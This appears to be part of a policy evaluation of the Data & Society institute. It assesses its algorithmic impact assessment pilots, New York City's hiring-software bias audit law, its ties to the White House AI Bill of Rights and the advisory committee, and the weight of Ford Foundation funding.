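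The first pilot was in San José. In July 2023 the city council told staff to evaluate whether software could spot vehicles parked for more than 72 hours. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle and drove it periodically through one district, and companies used the images to train their software. The software looked for potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes, but also for tents and vehicles that people were living in.

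*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes an assessment that the city's digital privacy office worked on with the lab during the pilot. Many of the residents who took part worked for immigrant rights, and the city contacted homeless people's organisations directly. Participants worried that the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waits for shelter.

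In 2024, before the assessment was finished, a front-page article in The Guardian revealed that the software was looking for tents and lived-in vehicles. After a public outcry, the city dropped those targets and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese give the newspaper much of the credit. The assessment had raised many of the same concerns, but the article got a faster response. The assessment may still have influenced the city's choice of road safety.

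It is less clear how completely the city changed course. In *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*, a September report for a local television station, Dorsey (2025) said the program was keeping roads clear of dumping, potholes and lived-in vehicles. The city's news release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, stresses accuracy and the automatic blurring of faces and licence plates. Those are real protections, but someone living in a van would also want to know whether the city responds to a correct detection by sending a social worker or a tow truck.

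City staff told the institute that a public assessment could have answered some of the article's concerns in advance. Young and Kneese now recommend holding some sessions in public, reporting directly to senior officials and working with journalists. They admit that assessors who work with journalists could lose the cooperation they need to get access to a system. They also see slowing a project down as a benefit, because it gives staff time to reconsider, though a city in a hurry would probably see the delay as another drawback.

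The lab's other two pilots looked at a service in South Africa for survivors of gender-based violence and a commercial wellness product in San Francisco. Participants warned that a system might retraumatise survivors or make people dependent on a chatbot. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a summary of the three pilots, concludes that people need no technical expertise to anticipate such problems, and warns that assessments may become symbolic if nothing obliges an organisation to act on them. Like the institute's interviews with workers, the pilots can't show how common a harm would be. The toolkit's acknowledgements name no funder.

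### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City made a much narrower method compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). New York City was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software.

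The audit's main result is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who advance to the next stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software advances 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software.

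The ratio also leaves out how high the rates are, so 6% and 4% give the same 0.67 as 60% and 40%. Selbst and colleagues had pointed out that the 0.8 rule is only the first step in a discrimination case. The employer can then argue that the test is necessary for the job, and the worker can answer that a fairer test would work as well.

Researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied how employers responded. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

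The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, or may have sent their notices by email. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some may have broken the law by keeping an audit private.

The law's definition makes these cases even harder to tell apart. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

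The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. That would make financial sense, because a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination suit can cost much more. The auditors' impressions are hard to check, but together with the published ratios they suggest that employers mostly publish flattering results.

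The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The law was also only a few months old at the time.

Even a number as simple as the impact ratio is hard to compare across audits. The city's rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Employers may also leave out some historical data if they disclose the omission. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and a fifth of the ratios in the published audits were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

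Here the institute's researchers and their co-authors do want more uniformity. They propose a single format, a central public collection of audits and a minimum acceptable ratio. They also argue that the law should cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

They still see some value in the law because it makes employers examine their software. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether that reduced discrimination, since no one has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

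Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations supported the Data & Society researchers on the study. Other donors, including the Siegel Family Endowment, supported the Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias.

Enforcement has been weak since then. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an industry blog post. One would expect few complaints if applicants can't tell whether the law covers the software that rejected them.

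The city has promised more proactive enforcement, and DLA Piper has warned employers that their risk is rising. But *Null Compliance* describes a law that relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Closer checks of posted audits would catch employers that publish poor ones but could easily miss those that publish none.

### Red-teaming and model capabilities

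Red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system for failures or harmful outputs. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, considers how AI evaluation is changing and how the public can take part in it, according to Data & Society's annual report. Involving the public extends the idea behind the lab's pilots, that people who will live with a system may notice problems its developers miss.

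Public participation, however, does little to identify dangers that come from a model's own capabilities. A community session starts from a known use in a known place, such as a camera on a city vehicle. A general-purpose model that can help someone break into a computer network can do so anywhere. An hour's discussion with residents is unlikely to reveal that ability, and impact ratios wouldn't reveal it either. Specialists need to test the model directly to find it.

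Moss and colleagues at the institute expected technical tests to make up most of any assessment, and the toolkit is meant to complement tests of system performance. They argue that such tests can't show what happens once a particular court or employer starts using the system. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves other evaluators to assess the most dangerous capabilities.

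## Influence on policy and on AI ethics

Data & Society has held many events with officials and given them a good deal of advice, and the White House cited one of its reports in a major document on AI. The events are weak evidence of influence, because officials go to many of them. An adopted rule would be strong evidence, at least if nobody else had proposed the same thing, but there is no binding rule that officials clearly took from the institute's work.

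### The White House review of big data

In January 2014 President Barack Obama put his counselor John Podesta in charge of a 90-day review of how big data affects people's lives, business, government and privacy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) helped organise three university conferences for the review. Data & Society hosted the second on March 17 with OSTP and New York University's Information Law Institute. Alondra Nelson, then a professor at Columbia University, was a panelist, according to NYU Law's *"Big Data" discussion features experts from NYU and the White House* (2014).

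The Executive Office of the President published the review, *Big Data*, on May 1, 2014. Podesta and his colleagues reported a "significant finding" that big data could undermine long-standing civil rights protections in housing, credit, jobs, health and education, even when nobody meant to discriminate. One of their examples was E-Verify, the federal system that employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. A 2009 evaluation found that it initially failed, wrongly, to confirm 0.3% of US citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens. Another example was a Boston phone app for detecting potholes, which could have steered repairs toward richer neighborhoods because poor and elderly people were less likely to have smartphones. Boston avoided this by first giving the app to road inspectors, who cover the whole city.

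According to Data & Society's *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of "Big Data"* (2014), the discussions in March "helped inform" the review, which is probably true, since that was the purpose of the conferences. There is better evidence for the influence of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that later co-hosted the institute's own conferences. The review cites the coalition's principles on big data in its passage on discriminatory algorithms. A White House follow-up report also acknowledged the principles' role, according to the coalition's *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* (2015).

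The review changed no law by itself. Civil rights advocates generally welcomed its warning about discrimination, but McKenzie (2014), in *Where the White House "Big Data" Report Falls Short*, reported concerns that the review's recommendations were too weak. The review may have influenced the institute as much as the reverse. Podesta's group called for more research on the harm that scores and algorithms cause, and two months later Ford approved its first listed grant to the institute, for work on similar topics.

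### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. It sets out principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Under these principles, for example, people should be protected from discrimination and able to reach a human who can correct a mistake.

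Several people behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had ties to the institute. Nelson left its board in February 2021 to become OSTP's deputy director for science and society, according to Data & Society (2021), and set out the idea for the Blueprint in an op-ed that October. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped write it. He worked at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, as he explained in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Data & Society (2022) announced on October 19 that he had joined its board, two weeks after the Blueprint came out.

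Venkatasubramanian already knew the institute's research well. In 2019 he co-wrote the paper on the five abstraction traps with danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler and two others. Friedler also went to OSTP, and announced the Blueprint with Nelson and Fields-Meyer in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes the "portability trap", the mistake of assuming that a system designed for one social setting will work in another. Some advice in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) closely resembles the paper. In it, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy warns that testing in one location or use "should not be assumed to transfer to another". The resemblance suggests that the paper may have influenced the Blueprint, but statisticians give the same warning, and none of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites the paper.

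One endnote cites the institute's 2021 report *Assembling Accountability* as one of four proposals for designing impact assessments. The others came from the Brookings Institution, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. AI Now had already published its proposal in 2018. OSTP clearly knew of *Assembling Accountability*, but would probably have recommended impact assessments without it.

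The institute also took part in the consultation, along with many others. OSTP met with more than 50 organisations, including Google, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce, and received 130 responses to a request for information on biometric technology. Data & Society is listed among both the organisations and the respondents. It did not co-host any of the six public panels that OSTP held with outside groups. The institute's personal ties to OSTP probably mattered more than any single publication.

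The Blueprint had no legal force. In *How to Read the White House's Blueprint* (2022), Janet Haven, the institute's executive director, described it as a "national values statement". In *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023), Hine and Floridi called the Blueprint promising but flawed, and argued that it needed legislation to work in the private sector. In July 2023, the institute's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* urged the government to apply the Blueprint across federal agencies.

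In January 2025 President Donald Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The Blueprint was a separate document, so the rescission did not formally cancel it, but The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* concluded that it was "likely no longer operative". The Blueprint also disappeared from the White House website, though the National Archives still has a copy. Its removal is weak evidence of hostility, because new administrations routinely replace the site.

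The Blueprint's influence may have lasted longer in the states. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* credits it with a "profound influence" on many state and local laws and guidelines. Even if so, a state that borrowed from the Blueprint did not necessarily borrow anything the institute had contributed.

### The advisory committee

In April 2022 the Secretary of Commerce appointed Haven and 26 others to the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to advise the president. The appointees also included executives from Google, Salesforce and Workday, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation. Haven served until 2025 and chaired the working group on rights, trust and safety, according to Data & Society's *Janet Haven*.

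Sitting on the committee is better evidence of influence than hosting a conference, because the chair of a working group can help decide what the group recommends. The government could still ignore the advice, and Haven had to reach agreement with members from the companies her institute studies.

On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump took office, the committee approved a draft report with ten priorities for the new administration. The first of its five themes was US competitiveness and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The committee still exists by law but seems to be doing little in public. It is managed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* showed no scheduled meetings when last updated in July 2026. The list of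 current members is available only by email request.

### Congress, the states and New York City

With fewer allies in the White House, the institute turned to Congress. On June 5, 2025, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the federal government's use of AI. In *Data & Society Statement for the Record*, Marwick and Chen (2025) argued that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, had broken federal law by gaining access to personal data. They also warned that untested AI would damage public services, and called on agencies to follow procurement law when buying it.

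They argued in part that pooling government data can make it less accurate as well as less private. People fill in census forms expecting that nobody will check their answers against immigration or criminal records. Some taxpayers report income from gambling or illegal activity because tax law limits who can see their returns. If agencies combine these records, people have a reason to lie or not to answer.

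Data & Society's 2025 annual report calls the statement "congressional testimony". This is a generous description, because the five witnesses listed in the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) include nobody from the institute, which contributed in writing. Members of Congress can question a witness, but they can easily leave a written statement unread.

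The House had recently passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Brian Chen, the institute's policy director, and his colleague Serena Oduro published a brief against the ban. At the June hearing, Representative Ayanna Pressley attacked the ban and submitted a letter from a committee of Massachusetts legislators, according to the Office of Rep. Pressley's *In Hearing, Pressley Emphasizes Need to Regulate AI* (2025). The Senate removed the ban from the bill that summer after opposition from advocates for states' rights and children's interests online, among others, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The ban would probably have failed even without the institute's opposition.

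The victory was also incomplete, because Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, to curb state regulation of AI, as Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* describes. An executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, so a lasting national rule depends on Congress. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), which favors faster adoption, describes two possible majorities, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who would restrain technology companies, and one of pragmatists in both parties who would speed up the use of AI. The first would presumably be much more receptive to the institute.

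The institute's work with states is harder to verify. In its annual report, the institute claims that it worked with "state leaders in Colorado and California" to assess where AI helps or harms communities. The report's Colorado link leads to an article about how the technology industry helped delay the state's AI law, and its California link leads to the San José pilot, which involved a city government. The institute may have advised state officials in private, but the linked pages don't document this.

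The evidence of access is clearer in New York City. The city's Commission on Government Efficiency invited Chen to a hearing in June 2026. In his *Statement for the Record Regarding Modernizing Government and Streamlining Government Technology* (Chen, 2026), he recommended smaller models built for specific tasks, which can be cheaper and make it easier to change suppliers. He also wanted the city to consult residents and workers before buying a system and to have independent experts test it. Seven of his 15 footnotes cite the institute's own publications, including *Assembling Accountability*, so its advice drew directly on its research.

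Chen's strongest point was that the best time for a city to demand tests and protections is before it signs a contract, when it has the most power over the supplier. His claim that AI remains "error-laden" was much weaker. He supported it with a paper from June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which is poor evidence about the systems a city could buy in 2026.

The institute is still expanding its policy work. In October 2026, Data & Society and the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, announced three residents who will work on generative AI investment and policy.

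### Influence on AI ethics research

The institute has probably influenced other researchers more than it has influenced law. Two of the studies discussed earlier appeared at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic conference on the ethics of automated systems. The abstraction traps paper appeared there in 2019, and *Null Compliance*, on New York's hiring law, appeared in 2024. The institute produced both with university researchers, who share the credit.

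Other work from FAccT has had a more visible effect on policy. The Blueprint cites a paper on "model cards" from the same 2019 conference. These are short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. A developer can fill one in fairly easily. The abstraction traps are more a way of thinking, so a company could take them seriously without leaving any evidence that it had.

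Vocabulary is an even less reliable guide to the institute's influence. The Blueprint recommends "sociotechnical" approaches, and researchers at Google DeepMind use the same word for a way of evaluating generative AI. The word comes from studies of British coal mining around 1950. The institute helped make it common in discussions of AI, but others were using it too.

Nelson has praised the institute as one of the organisations "you want at the table", but this is weak evidence of its influence because she is a former board member and the quote appears on *Our Supporters*, a Data & Society fundraising page. The moves of Nelson, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian to OSTP are better evidence that the institute's circle was influential, though they don't show that the institute made their careers, since all three were established academics.

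### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Many AI safety researchers worry about far larger dangers than the ones the institute studies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with a departing colleague's warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10%, but disagrees with him. If Hubinger is even roughly right, a field that concentrates on hiring software and workplace surveillance is neglecting the most important risk.

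Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, takes nearly the opposite view. In November 2026 she separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Haven made a related case for acting on present harms when the Blueprint came out. She considered rules urgent because these technologies already affect people's lives in ways researchers are only beginning to understand.

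Khlaaf has a point about evidence. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, while a researcher can count how many employers publish a bias audit. But the lack of past cases is a poor reason to dismiss the risk, because nobody can have statistics on a catastrophe that has never happened, and engineers routinely plan for accidents they have never seen.

Even if Hubinger is right, present harms still need attention, because a person rejected for a job by faulty software needs a remedy now. It is harder to decide how to divide limited money. A funder who took Hubinger's estimate seriously would want to pay for direct tests of models as well as research like the institute's.

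### How much credit belongs to Ford

Ford was one of six sponsors of the March 2014 conference, alongside the Sloan, MacArthur, Knight and Robert Wood Johnson foundations and Microsoft Research. Ford's database lists no grant to the institute before July 2014, so the size of Ford's contribution is unknown.

Ford was providing general support when the institute published *Assembling Accountability* and while Haven sat on the advisory committee. That money may have paid some of her salary, or for the time staff spent on comments to the government. But the MacArthur Foundation's money could equally have covered these costs. Its 2020 grant provided $900,000 over three years for general operations, or $300,000 a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*. Ford's August 2021 grant provided $325,000 a year, some of it for Labor Futures.

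MacArthur also made grants specifically for policy work. In 2014 it gave $400,000, eight times Ford's first listed grant, for research on "intelligent systems" that was to include legal recommendations. In 2023 it gave $40,000 for work on putting the Blueprint into practice. The Blueprint had already been released, so this grant can't have affected its text.

Without Ford's funding, the institute would probably have been somewhat smaller, but the main policy decisions would probably have been the same. The Leadership Conference was already pressing the White House on discrimination, AI Now had already proposed impact assessments, and the ban on state laws had many opponents.

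But Ford also funded some of those other groups. Upturn, which received a BUILD grant from Ford in 2017, met with OSTP about the Blueprint, and one of its project directors spoke on a panel. Ford's influence on AI policy may therefore be considerably larger than its influence through Data & Society, but measuring it would require tracing Ford's grants across the whole field.
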